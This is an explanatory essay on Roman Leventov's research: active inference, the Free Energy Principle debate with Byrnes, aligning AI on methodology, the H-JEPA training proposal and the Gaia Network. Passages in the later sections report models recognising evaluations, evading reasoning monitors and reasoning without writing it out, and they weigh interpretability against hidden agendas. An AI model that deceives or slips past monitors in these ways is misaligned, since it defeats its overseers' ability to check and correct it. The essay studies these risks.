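# Roman Leventov on active inference, the Gaia Network and aligning AI at the scale of civilisation

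## Who is Roman Leventov, and why does he build on active inference?

Roman Leventov is an independent researcher who writes about intelligence, agency and the safety of artificial intelligence. Most of his work appears on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. His main posts run from December 2022, when he published a long essay on AI systems as agents, to June 2025, when he wrote about personal AI agents. Between those dates he proposed a way of organising safety research and wrote about institutions, online debate and AI companions. In the same period, he and Rafael Kaufmann set out the Gaia Network, a planned web of probabilistic models. Leventov is also a founding member of the Gaia Consortium, which wants to create a decentralised system for collective sense-making and decision-making.

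Much of this work uses active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives by updating a model of the world and acts to bring about the observations it prefers. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it alongside the Free Energy Principle, a more general claim about any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings. Leventov thinks we should design the intelligence that people, institutions and machines form together, so he wants one vocabulary for all of them.

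### How active inference works

An active inference agent starts with a generative model: a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. It also holds a belief about which hidden state obtains. "Belief" is a technical word here. It means a probability distribution, and a thermostat can have one. When an observation arrives, the agent revises its belief so as to lower its variational free energy, which is a quantity of information and has nothing to do with heat or work:

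F = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

Here s is the hidden state, o is the observation and q(s) is the agent's current belief about the state. The posterior, p(s|o), is the belief that Bayes's rule would give after the observation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The surprise, −ln p(o), is large when the observation had a low probability under the model. The surprise is fixed for a given model and observation, so the agent can then lower F only by moving its belief towards the posterior.

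Suppose a model of a farming district gives drought a prior probability of 0.2, and a low yield a probability of 0.9 with drought and 0.3 without. The overall probability of a low yield is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, so the surprise when one occurs is 0.868 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Bayes's rule puts the posterior probability of drought at 0.18 / 0.42, or 0.429. An agent that keeps its belief at 0.2 has a free energy of 0.984 nats, because its belief lies 0.117 nats from the posterior. An agent that updates to 0.429 has a free energy of 0.868 nats. The difference, 0.117 nats when calculated from the unrounded figures, is the free energy reduction, which the designers of the Gaia Network want to use as a unit of account.

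Free energy also equals complexity minus accuracy, as *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) explains. Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the data. In the drought example, the revision adds 0.134 nats of complexity and 0.251 of accuracy, which gives the same net fall. An agent that minimises free energy therefore moves its belief further from the prior only while doing so adds more accuracy than complexity.

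None of this yet says what to do. To choose, the agent scores each available plan by its expected free energy, which in words is:

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected log-preference for the outcomes)

The agent prefers plans with lower scores. Before the harvest, the adviser in the example can calculate that checking the yield will provide, on average, 0.127 nats of information about drought. If two plans promise equally welcome outcomes and only one includes the check, that plan gets the lower score, so curiosity doesn't have to be added separately. If the check uses up something the agent wants to keep, that loss counts against the information gained. The agent's preferences are expressed as another probability distribution, over the observations it would like to have, whereas a conventional learning agent would have a separate reward signal.

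### One theory for cells, firms and AI systems

The Free Energy Principle holds that any system which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it minimised variational free energy. It describes the boundary between the two as a Markov blanket, a set of variables such that, once their state is known, knowing the inside adds no information about the outside. For instance, air temperature affects the internal organs only through the skin. Because the inside can track the outside only through the blanket, a physicist can interpret the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside. Friston and colleagues apply this interpretation to systems and their components at every scale, "from rocks to rockstars."

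Leventov took up the idea in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI* (2022), where he combines Friston's work with that of Chris Fields, who has recast the principle in quantum terms, and the biologist Michael Levin. He reasons that if nearly anything with a boundary is formally an agent, arguing over whether a given system is "really" one is a waste of time. Systems still differ in how competent they are, how flexible their preferences are, and how far one can persuade them instead of rewiring them. Levin proposes settling such matters by experiment, treating a system at whatever level of agency gives the most efficient prediction and control.

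Leventov applies this quite literally. He counts both neural networks and whole lineages of them, such as the one from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, as agents. He includes the developers' beliefs in the lineage's internal states because the developers do its planning. In his view, a company that surrounds a customer with support staff who speak the customer's language makes the customer more predictable, just as a cell's environment makes the cell more predictable by filling up with similar cells. In *Institutional economics through the lens of scale-free regulative development* (2024), he extends the approach to economies, linking the economist Mushtaq Khan's work on how a society's past shapes its institutions to theories of how organisms develop.

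Leventov wants a scale-free theory, one that holds alike for cells, people, firms and civilisations, because a very capable AI might redesign itself and abandon deep learning. A theory of deep networks would then stop applying, while a general physical theory of agency would still hold. This is a fair argument that the general theory would last longer, but it leaves open how much a theory that survives every change of design can predict about any one design. Leventov himself lists cases where something narrower may do better, such as game theory for players in a game, or an idiosyncratic description for an agent stuck in a fixed mode of behaviour. He adds that the extreme case, an agent that cannot rewire itself at all, is very common in AI.

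### The dispute with Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, dislikes the breadth that attracts Leventov and set out his objections in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Leventov published a section-by-section response within days, *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023).

Byrnes agrees that the human cortex holds a generative model, predicts incoming sensations and corrects itself by something loosely like Bayesian inference. He calls this a real hypothesis that could turn out false. But he objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

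Byrnes first argues that the Free Energy Principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. It follows from premises like "this thing maintains itself", so anything derived from it could be derived directly from those premises. Being a tautology isn't a flaw in itself. Noether's theorem, which ties symmetries in physics to conserved quantities, is also one, and physicists keep running into it whether they mean to or not. But Byrnes has yet to find a claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the Free Energy Principle than without it.

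Leventov grants that the principle is a mathematical tool that needs no evidence, and says the empirical content is in active inference. His most important concession in the exchange is that, as he reads the recent mathematics, the principle concerns only a system's beliefs about the present. Beliefs about the future, and the choice of plans based on them, are extra assumptions. He therefore treats active inference as "merely inspired by" the principle, and faults much of the literature for obscuring the gap. This answers the charge of tautology, but part of the appeal of active inference was that it seemed to follow from physics, and on Leventov's own account the part of the theory that deals with agents does not.

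Leventov's 2022 essay offers one test of active inference with its extra assumptions. The theory predicts that a chatbot trained only on existing text should start asking users to clarify ambiguous requests, even if its training dialogues contain no such questions. He would consider this strong confirmation, or weaker confirmation if the habit appeared only after training on human feedback. But he also allows that a network's architecture might block curiosity, so a failure would count against the theory much less than a success could count for it.

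Byrnes also complains that the principle applies equally to bacteria and people, which makes it a poor starting point for questions about human creativity or consciousness. Leventov replies that a general framework is valuable because it is general. Nobody knows whether the first artificial general intelligence will be a reinforcement learning agent (one trained by reward), a language model or a swarm, and safety researchers need concepts that fit all of these. The two are partly addressing different questions. Byrnes wants to know how a particular brain works, while Leventov wants terms for discussing machines that do not exist yet, and a framework can help with the second even if it is useless for the first.

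Byrnes has the more convincing examples on whether narrower theories work better. He asks what happens to a heater if its thermostat's spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before it switches on. These questions are much easier to answer if you think of the set-up as a feedback loop than if you think of the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature. Leventov responds that control theory becomes a very incomplete guide once systems are grown or trained rather than engineered. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's point about the thermostat.

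Byrnes also imagines a lizard whose brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm to keep its temperature steady, and says the sensible description is the one that names the algorithm. Leventov objects that imposing reinforcement learning on a lizard is no more justified than imposing active inference, but this misses Byrnes's stipulation that the brain runs reinforcement learning. Leventov's better argument is that active inference is more general. When observations carry no random noise and the agent's internal dynamics follow their most likely path exactly, its equations reduce to a standard form of reinforcement learning. In that limit, though, the two theories make the same predictions, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Leventov finds active inference more convenient because it gives "goal" a plain meaning, as a belief about the future.

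Several of the remaining objections concern that move. Byrnes says that a weather-forecasting supercomputer predicts in the ordinary sense and a thermostat does not, and that using one word for both hides what is special about the cortex. Leventov complains that Byrnes never defines the distinction, and points to a philosophical literature on it that he admits he barely understands. Byrnes adds that perceiving and acting cannot be the same algorithm, because a failed prediction is followed by the right answer, while a failed action does not reveal what one should have done. Leventov agrees that brains usually implement the two separately, and says one should study the coupled system as well as its parts.

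In December 2024 Byrnes added that people can want things they don't expect, and vice versa. Expected free energy allows for this, since calculating it involves comparing a forecast of what a plan will bring with a separate distribution of what the agent would prefer. But the objection counts against calling both of them beliefs, as if the difference were minor.

Leventov offered the DishBrain experiment as a case where active inference explains something that narrower theories cannot easily explain. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human and rodent neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received a regular signal when their activity moved the paddle to the ball and an irregular one when it missed. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should get better at the game. Kagan's team reported apparent learning within five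 minutes, which was absent in control conditions, and found that it required feedback on the results of the neurons' actions. Leventov argues that a uniform culture has no brain regions or pathways that could explain its behaviour, so the alternative to active inference would be to simulate every neuron.

A commenter who looked at the paper's figures was unimpressed. The average rally was about one hit, the paddle seemed to take up almost half the screen, and later play was only slightly better than early play. Leventov replied that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and had deferred to its results. He also conceded that at this scale nobody could tell active inference apart from a form of reinforcement learning without rewards. Even if the learning was real, that concession removes most of the example's value as evidence for active inference. It is also hard to reconcile with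 *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* (2023), published a month earlier, where he wrote that DishBrain "showed" minimising surprise to be imperative for living systems. That claim is too broad to rest on one disputed experiment on cultured cells.

### Does the mathematics hold?

Byrnes took the principle's mathematics as given. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai went through the original derivation and gave counterexamples to its central lemma, the step that lets Friston read a system's internal motion as Bayesian inference. Part of the problem was how to define a boundary. One definition requires that nothing outside a system directly drives its internal and active states, while another requires that inside and outside be statistically independent given the blanket, and neither condition implies the other. They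 also observed that the distance between the belief a system encodes and the correct posterior, 0.117 nats in the drought example, has no upper limit.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but that none invalidated the principle. They wrote that it applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no state is influenced by all the others, and that early versions had not made this explicit. They called the unlimited distance unremarkable because the method requires only that free energy never fall below surprise.

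The repair narrows the claim that anything with a boundary is an agent, but how much depends on how common suitable boundaries are. In *One person's modus ponens* (2022), Maxwell Ramstead cites work suggesting that they are nearly universal, because the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems gain dimensions, provided one accepts "soft" blankets that leak a little. This makes the principle broad again and revives Byrnes's worry, because a property that nearly everything has is little help in telling things apart.

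Flames and organisms posed a different problem, since their boundaries move and they exchange matter with their surroundings. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the technical objections to the older literature's focus on static blankets. But *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still names generality as the core criticism, and notes Friston's position that falsifiability is not a clear goal for a mathematical construct. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (October 2026) describes the critiques as debated, and cautions that the free energy equations can fit a physical system that performs no Bayesian inference.

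The criticism by Biehl and his co-authors applies less to Leventov's engineering plans than to the other half of his programme, where he describes companies and language models as active inference agents although nobody built them that way. They do not dispute models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, and a programmer who writes active inference software makes that assumption.

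### One theory among several

Leventov's own main worry about active inference is that it assumes an agent can combine all its beliefs into a single coherent probability distribution, which he thinks most real agents cannot do. He calls this problem cognitive dissonance, or, in technical terms, intrinsic contextuality. Suppose a scientist models a brain once with control theory and once with active inference, and the two models give incompatible forecasts. To choose between them, the scientist needs information about the context that neither model contains. An agent with unlimited memory and computing time would avoid this problem, but no physical agent has either. Leventov suspects that the eventual theory of decision will use mathematics from quantum theory, and active inference had no quantum version when he wrote in 2023. He therefore calls the present theory "doomed" as a general account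 of agency, in the way Newtonian mechanics is doomed, but expects it to remain just as useful.

This fits his view of theories in general. In *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* he treats them as tools that are all wrong but mostly useful, and asks researchers to apply competing theories to the same design and compare their predictions. He wants to draw on many fields, including neuroscience, control theory, network theory, cryptography and the study of resilience. His model is the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre where specialists from different disciplines work on shared problems. He says each researcher should bring deep knowledge of a few of these fields to a team, rather than a shallow knowledge of them all. He still prefers scale-free theories where they exist, again because they are more likely to still apply after an AI system redesigns itself.

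A follow-up post, *For alignment, we should simultaneously use multiple theories* (2023), turns this into a proposal for dividing research effort. Leventov argues that any model of human values much simpler than a human being will miss something, so putting nearly all the effort into one theory brings diminishing returns. In his example, which uses figures he admits are fictitious, one theory might capture 90% of what matters, a second might raise the total to 95% and a third to 97%. He would back at most five to seven existing theories, chosen for their rigour, their supporting evidence, whether an AI laboratory or influential researcher already uses them, and how easily engineers could build them into software. The plan depends on the theories missing different things. Leventov thinks it very unlikely that they all miss the same thing, but he gives no argument for this, and several of his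 favourites draw on the same small circle of authors.

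## Why does he want AI to share our ways of reasoning rather than our goals?

In *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), which began as a comment on a post by the researcher Nate Soares, Leventov argues that people and AI systems should first come to share ways of reasoning. Agreement on goals would then largely follow. He thinks AI safety researchers misplace the emphasis by focusing on goals. They often describe alignment as giving a system the right goal, and one of their worries is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that seemed to learn one goal in training pursues another in new conditions.

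He starts from how an active inference agent chooses. The agent compares plans, each a chain of predicted states and actions (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on), takes the first step of the plan with the best score, and then reconsiders. What we would call a goal is just one of the predicted states in the chain. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. A goal is a tentative prediction inside a plan, and the agent can change or drop it at any step.
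2. The agent's plans come from its generative model.
3. Two agents with the same generative model should, in principle, arrive at the same predictions and plans.
4. Two agents that differ in method and science will interpret the same goal differently, so their agreement on it will break down.
5. Therefore we should align generative models, and aligning goals without them is futile.

Leventov divides a generative model into three overlapping parts. Methodology is how the agent reasons, including its standards of evidence, logic and way of deliberating about ethics. Science is how the world changes, from the laws of physics to rules of thumb about markets. Fact is the current state of the world, such as the level of CO2 in the atmosphere. He ranks them in that order. Two parties that agree on how to weigh evidence can work through their scientific disagreements, and shared science then helps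 them settle the facts.

Leventov's example is asking an AI to "make people happy". The AI would need a scientific account of happiness and a way to tell whether people are happy. It would also need an ethics, because the request doesn't say how many people must be happy, whether other living things may suffer in the process, whether the happiness of AIs counts, or whether uploading human minds to computers is acceptable. Without agreement on all this, he writes, the request is "a gamble with infinitesimal chances" of success.

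The example supports the fourth premise for goals as open-ended as happiness, but narrower goals need less agreement. A Catholic surgeon and an atheist anaesthetist may disagree about the basis of ethics and still agree to remove an appendix, because they share the relevant medical knowledge and can both see whether the operation worked. "Futile" is therefore too strong for goals whose results people can easily check.

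### Would shared reasoning settle what agents want?

A reader of the post objected to the third premise. If you clone an agent and put both copies in an environment that can support only one, they must compete, even though they are identical and in a sense have the same goal. Leventov accepted this as "a valid caveat" and said he should have taken more account of game theory.

The caveat weakens his position more than his short reply suggests. Each copy means itself by "I survive", so identical reasoning leads them to plans that can't both succeed. Leventov later added that even agents who agree on methodology and science usually still need to communicate and coordinate. That helps when there is a bargain both sides can accept, but there may not be one when there are only enough resources for one copy.

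Preferences cause a further problem because active inference treats them as part of the generative model. If two agents with "the same generative model" must have the same preferences, the third premise is plausible apart from cases like the clones. But aligning the models then includes aligning what the agents want, which was the original difficulty. If the agents need to share only methodology, science and facts to have "the same generative model", the premise is false.

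Suppose two advisers to the drought-prone district agree that irrigating gives a 0.8 probability of a full harvest with a low river, and a 0.2 probability of a poor harvest with a full river. They also agree that saving the water reverses those odds. The first adviser's preference distribution puts 0.9 on the full harvest and 0.1 on the full river, and the second adviser's does the opposite. If neither plan provides more information than the other, the first adviser's expected free energy is 0.545 nats for irrigating and 1.863 for saving, so the first adviser chooses irrigating, which has the lower figure. The second adviser's figures are reversed, so the second adviser chooses saving. More evidence about the water or the crops won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about both.

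Some preferences may be impossible to change by argument. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, told Daniel Filan in the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that an active inference agent would, by default, simply try to make its environment more predictable. The theory adds drives through "fixed priors", which are beliefs that evidence does not revise. People whose body temperature is falling can't feel fine just by updating their expectations, so they put on a sweater. An AI without that prior could share our standards of evidence and know everything about cold, but not care whether anyone was warm.

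Leventov could answer that ethical deliberation is part of methodology. If sound deliberation leads every competent reasoner to the same preferences, an AI that shared our methodology would come to share our preferences too. That competent reasoners would converge in this way is a strong claim about ethics, and his proposals for teaching methodology to an AI depend on something like it.

### Textbooks for an exemplary actor

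Leventov says that before we can align an AI on methodology we have to learn it ourselves, by developing a theory of intelligent agents in which epistemology, rationality, logic and ethics fit together. *Aligning an H-JEPA agent via training* (May 2023) describes how an AI might use such a theory. It proposes an "exemplary actor" built around a language model much stronger than any available then, at the level he expected of GPT-5 or GPT-6. Its developers would give it approved textbooks on epistemology, rationality, ethics, physics and other disciplines, along with tools such as a protein-folding program and a knowledge base.

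The exemplary actor takes a written description of a situation, drafts a plan and explains why it is the best one. It then loads a textbook, criticises the plan using the textbook's theory and revises it, ignoring forced or trivial criticisms. It repeats this with each textbook in the set, going through the whole set again until no textbook leads to a change.

The model he had in mind now exists, at least in name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The textbooks are harder to produce. Leventov wrote that there was no satisfactory scientific theory of ethics or of consciousness, and left it to scientists at the AI laboratories to develop such theories with the model's help. He also saw a risk that a finished theory of ethics would favour replacing humans with another conscious form of life. An AI that faithfully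 applied such a theory would count as methodologically aligned with anyone who accepted it, but would still be catastrophic for the people it replaced.

He also warned that the underlying model has to be able to think through hostile plans to anticipate them, so anyone who gained direct access to it could use it to design a weapon. He added that its reasoning might be too densely connected for people to follow, and that its explanations might not reflect how it reached its plans. Leventov hoped that repeated criticism would remove most unfounded conclusions, and doubted that a model could carry a coherent agenda of its own through the process undetected.

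Recent evidence makes this last danger more serious. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The exemplary actor's critiques apply to written plans and explanations. They could catch a bad plan however the model arrived at it, but they would have trouble catching one that satisfies every textbook and also serves a purpose the model has not written down.

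### From written plans to an H-JEPA agent

Steven Byrnes asked Leventov for a concrete procedure that would make an AI follow the correct versions of these disciplines. Leventov suggested using the exemplary actor's plans to train another kind of agent, based on the Hierarchical Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (H-JEPA) that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An H-JEPA agent predicts the future in compressed internal representations, at several levels of detail, and searches for the plan that minimises a cost function.

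In Leventov's version, the exemplary actor writes plans and explanations for an unlimited number of imaginary situations. The agent learns from them using GFlowNets, a method for training networks to generate outputs with probability proportional to a reward. One network learns to turn a written plan into an internal one, another to explain an internal plan in words, and a third to produce internal plans directly from the current state of the world and a target. Leventov thinks this resembles how people plan, since we often reach a decision without words and justify it in words afterwards. The obvious risk is that the agent will learn to give good-sounding explanations for whatever it plans to do. To counter this, he would also train it on the exemplary actor's early drafts, as examples of what not to produce.

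LeCun's design has a separate module that adds the agent's built-in costs, such as damage to its body, to learned social and ethical ones. Leventov points out that if the agent's own destruction has infinite cost, the agent could never sacrifice itself, however great the social benefit. His version drops the module, because the exemplary actor has already weighed both kinds of cost in the plans the agent learns from.

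The proposal has practical problems, most of which Leventov identifies himself. Training the agent could cost orders of magnitude more than training the language model, and a revised textbook would mean training the agent again. The language model would have to stay in use for this retraining, so the danger of someone gaining direct access to it would remain. When a commenter asked why anyone who already had an aligned language-model system would build the H-JEPA agent, Leventov conceded that there was little reason to. He thought it might be worth doing if language models could be aligned but lacked some essential grounding in the senses, which he considered rather unlikely.

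LeCun has since worked on combining the two kinds of system in a different way. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) adapt JEPA's training objective to language models themselves. They want better training methods, and they don't test whether an AI can learn ethics or epistemology from an exemplary actor.

### The missing theory of ethics

Leventov wants an ethical theory he calls "scale-free ethics", and *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* outlines how researchers might develop it. He regards human values as rules of thumb for particular environments, such as a family or a profession, which people use because they lack a principled theory. Most moral philosophers and religions have tried to derive general principles from these intuitions. He thinks this has left us unprepared for robots, chimaeras and organoids (small lab-grown pieces of tissue that resemble organs).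 He would rather start from a theory of cognition, as Kant did, but one based on better science than Kant had.

He starts from the theory that living systems minimise surprise. He admits that this is "not yet an informative ethical principle", and two of his open questions show how far it is from being one.

One question is whose surprise an agent should minimise. A neuron belongs to a person, who belongs to a family, an employer and a country. A rota that makes life predictable for the employer may make it chaotic for the family. Leventov notes that letting every part look after only itself contradicts our moral intuitions, but he has no rule for choosing the right level. The other question is over what timescale the agent should minimise surprise. It may be able to reduce its surprise a lot over one year or a little over ten, and current theories don't say which it should choose. For example,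 a district that drains its aquifer gets reliable harvests now but very unreliable ones later.

Consciousness makes the project harder still. A species or population survives much longer than any of its members, so by Leventov's measure it is better at minimising surprise, but it is far less conscious, if it is conscious at all. Most people think the world would have little or no value without consciousness. Leventov wants scale-free ethics either to account for this intuition or to explain why it is wrong.

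It is also unclear how anyone would test the theory. Leventov doesn't trust existing moral theories or human communities as checks, because both grew out of the intuitions he hopes to improve on. He suggests looking to the brain instead, where populations of neurons might have "got ethics right" over millions of years. But long survival only shows that an arrangement works well enough to persist. Ant colonies have persisted for a very long time by sacrificing their workers, and few people would consider them a moral example. Leventov's own point about consciousness is another reason to doubt that survival is a sign of value.

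Judging by their titles, none of Leventov's LessWrong posts from June 2023 to June 2025 presents a finished theory. The gap is serious because he treats ethics as part of methodology and wants AI systems to learn methodology first.

### What he predicted about language models

Leventov wants AI systems to learn this curriculum step by step as developers train them, so it matters what kind of agent a language model is. A December 2023 paper by Kulveit and colleagues describes language models as "atypical" active inference agents. Kulveit told Filan that the models mainly lacked a fast loop between action and perception. When you move your hand, you see it move at once. A language model in its initial training only takes in text, like an agent that perceives but never acts. Once people use it, its outputs change the world, but the consequences get back into its learning slowly, if at all.

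A year earlier, in *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Leventov had made several predictions that depend on similar features of language models.

The first was that self-evidencing would grow. He expected a chatbot trained only on existing text to start predicting conversations between itself and its user, instead of imitating the conversations in its training data. Researchers could measure this by checking how strongly the model's internal representation of "self" was active. He thought ChatGPT did not yet do this reliably, since users could use the right prompt to make it drop its role.

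Today's chatbots present themselves as particular assistants because their developers train them to. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes research into the ideal "assistant" persona for its models and attempts to implement that persona. A stable character in a model like Claude therefore can't show that self-evidencing arises without such training, which was the interesting part of Leventov's prediction. He also didn't give a date or say what level of activation would count as success, so the prediction is too vague to score.

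He also claimed that language models plan during training but not in deployment, except within a chat. He reasoned that a deployed model has no information about the order of its separate runs, so it has no future to plan for. Within a chat, the history records the order of the replies, so the model can anticipate what comes next.

Taken literally, this prediction has failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Such work involves planning and is hardly a chat. The agent also sees the result of each action before taking the next, which closes much of the gap that Kulveit described, although this need not change the model's parameters. Leventov's reasoning holds up better than his wording, because a long task supplies an ordered history just as a chat does. But if "chat" includes such tasks, he was predicting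 only that a model can't plan across runs when nothing carries over between them. An agent would get around that limit by leaving notes for its next run.

His third prediction has done worse. Leventov was very sceptical that chat models would learn to tell training from deployment unless developers marked the difference. He expected the training data to include old conversations between users and earlier versions of the same chatbot, so training and deployment would look alike.

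Models have become good at a closely related task, recognising when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testing is different from training, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on "metagaming" in each, so the finding doesn't strictly refute the prediction. Leventov could add that he was discussing pure language models, whereas developers now also train their models by reinforcement learning on tasks. But he expected models to be unable to tell artificial conversations from real ones, and a model that recognises tests is strong evidence against that.

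The last prediction was about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Leventov concluded that very good interpretability tools are necessary and "pretty much sufficient" for catching a sharp left turn, a sudden jump in an AI's capabilities that its alignment does not survive. Active inference treats having a goal as believing "I'm an agent that pursues goal X", so he expected a model's goals to appear as connections between its representation of itself and its representations of those goals. He argued that these connections would have to grow strong before the model became clever enough to hide them, which would give researchers time to notice.

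Later developments support the claim that such tools are necessary. Lindsey says that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour, and worries that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as it does more of its thinking without writing it down. In the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that Anthropic's interpretability work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being evaluated influenced his team's direction.

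It is much less clear whether the tools would be sufficient, because nobody has tools as good as Leventov had in mind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and his colleagues said they had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems they could make measurable progress on. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the tools now used for monitoring are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This counts against relying on interpretability alone today, but it can't refute Leventov's prediction about "very good" tools, since he never said how good they would have to be. Even if a detector were perfect, developers would still have to decide to stop when it warned them.

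## How would the Gaia Network work?

The Gaia Network is the part of Leventov's programme that comes closest to engineering, and much of it is Rafael Kaufmann's work. Kaufmann and Leventov presented the design in *Gaia Network: a practical, incremental pathway to Open Agency Architecture* (2023). Open Agency Architecture is a plan by the AI safety researcher Davidad, who wants advanced AI to build a formal model of the world so that people can check AI plans against it. Kaufmann is the main author of the follow-up, *Gaia Network: An Illustrated Primer* (2024), which explains the mechanics, and his company, Digital Gaia, built the prototype. The project is unrelated to GaiaNet, the decentralised network for running AI models that *State of Gaia Q4 2025* (2025) describes.

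Kaufmann and Leventov compare their network to the Web. Instead of linked pages, it would have probabilistic causal models that exchange what they learn. Anyone could host a model, and rival models of the same thing could coexist, whereas Wikipedia has to settle on one article. Like HTTP for the Web, the Gaia protocol would provide a standard set of operations, in this case for publishing, finding, updating and querying models. It requires only that a model's owner specify what in the world the model is about, and that the model work with approximate Bayesian inference so that other participants can interpret its contents as claims about probabilities.

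### One maize trial, step by step

The primer follows a plant geneticist who has developed a new strain of maize. The geneticist has two harvests from each of four fields, two of which grew ordinary maize and two the new strain. The ordinary maize averages 16.25 per harvest and the new strain 35.75, a gain of 19.5 (Kaufmann gives no units). Each pair of fields includes one with good soil and one with bad, and the new strain had less rain on average, so neither soil nor rain accounts for the gain. But no field grew both strains, so some other difference between the fields could account for part of it.

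The geneticist first writes a model of how strain, soil and rainfall affect yield, and ties it to its target, the four fields. A target can also be general, such as all farms. Once tied to a target, the model is a Gaia agent, or node. A machine-readable "context" specifies which data the model receives, which actions it controls, if any, and how both relate to its variables. The maize model is hierarchical, so the yield of one field depends on the strain's average yield, which depends on how much this kind of genetic technique usually adds.

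Next, the geneticist links the model's parameters to the Gaia Ontology, a shared vocabulary that defines each parameter exactly. This is easy to get wrong. Kaufmann's sample code links the gain to an entry called "YieldImprovementPct", apparently a percentage, but the model adds it to the control yield as an amount. The trial's gain is 19.5 as an amount and 120 as a percentage, so an honest mix-up like this could badly distort the shared estimate. Kaufmann expects contributors to publish "lens models" that translate between studies with different definitions, and accepts that some translations will lose information.

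For each linked parameter, the software then fetches a pooled distribution of what other studies have found and uses it as the prior. Kaufmann calls this a meta-analysis on the fly, and contrasts it with combing through thousands of PDFs and copying numbers out by hand. The pooled mean and variance are weighted averages (or some other combination) of the means and variances in the individual studies. Suppose two earlier studies put the gain at 10 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 4. With equal weights and simple averaging, the pooled distribution has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 4.

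Now the geneticist fits the model. If the trial's own estimate of 19.5 has a standard deviation of 3, Bayes's rule gives it a weight of 0.64 and the prior a weight of 0.36, because the more precise estimate counts for more. The posterior has a mean of 16.4 and a standard deviation of 2.4.

The geneticist publishes the study by committing it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The network stores the posterior for each linked parameter and passes it to other studies of the same parameter and to broader models, such as a forecast of global food security. The harvest data stay private. Each study keeps its estimates in an append-only chain, so it can add new ones but can't delete old ones.

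This risks counting evidence twice. The geneticist's 16.4 already includes the earlier results of 10 and 12. Averaging all three gives 12.8, but averaging the earlier results with the trial's own result of 19.5 gives 13.8. Kaufmann notes that users can switch off the link to isolate what their own study contributes. A working network would probably have to make such a correction automatically, or old results would keep gaining weight as they passed from study to study.

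### Who gets the credit, and who sets the weights?

Each node that receives a contribution measures how much the contribution lowered the node's free energy, and credits the contributor with that amount. Kaufmann leaves out the mathematics, but free energy equals surprise when inference is exact, so the credit can be calculated by comparing how surprising the trial's result is with and without the earlier studies. The surprise is 4.39 nats under a vague prior with mean zero and a standard deviation of 20, and 3.97 nats under the pooled prior, so the two earlier studies are together worth 0.42 nats of credit.

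Credit measured this way depends on the order in which studies arrive, because a later study has less uncertainty left to remove. In a draft whitepaper, Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team (2023) suggested Shapley values as one way to score contributions. A Shapley value averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. This is fairer, but the number of possible orders grows extremely fast with the number of contributors.

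It is also hard to compare credit across fields with different modelling habits. Kaufmann proposes a correction factor for each field, and eventually "local exchange rates" that participants would agree on. Even then, a nat of information about an unimportant soil parameter would count as much as a nat about whether the crop will fail. He recognises this and separates a study's epistemic impact, the uncertainty it removes, from its pragmatic impact, the decisions it improves, but the primer gives a worked-out measure only for epistemic impact.

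Each node also chooses its own weights for the studies in its pool. A simple method, which Kaufmann calls a "beauty contest", adds up the credit that other nodes have given a study. A "web of trust" method checks the pattern of who supports whom for signs of fraud. More elaborate methods use the publisher's credentials, an analysis of the code, or outside checks on the data. Two nodes can therefore reach different estimates from the same studies. A node that weights the earlier maize studies equally puts the gain at 11, while one that gives the first study a weight of 0.9 puts it at 10.2. Kaufmann expects nodes to converge eventually on the best weighting method for each kind of parameter.

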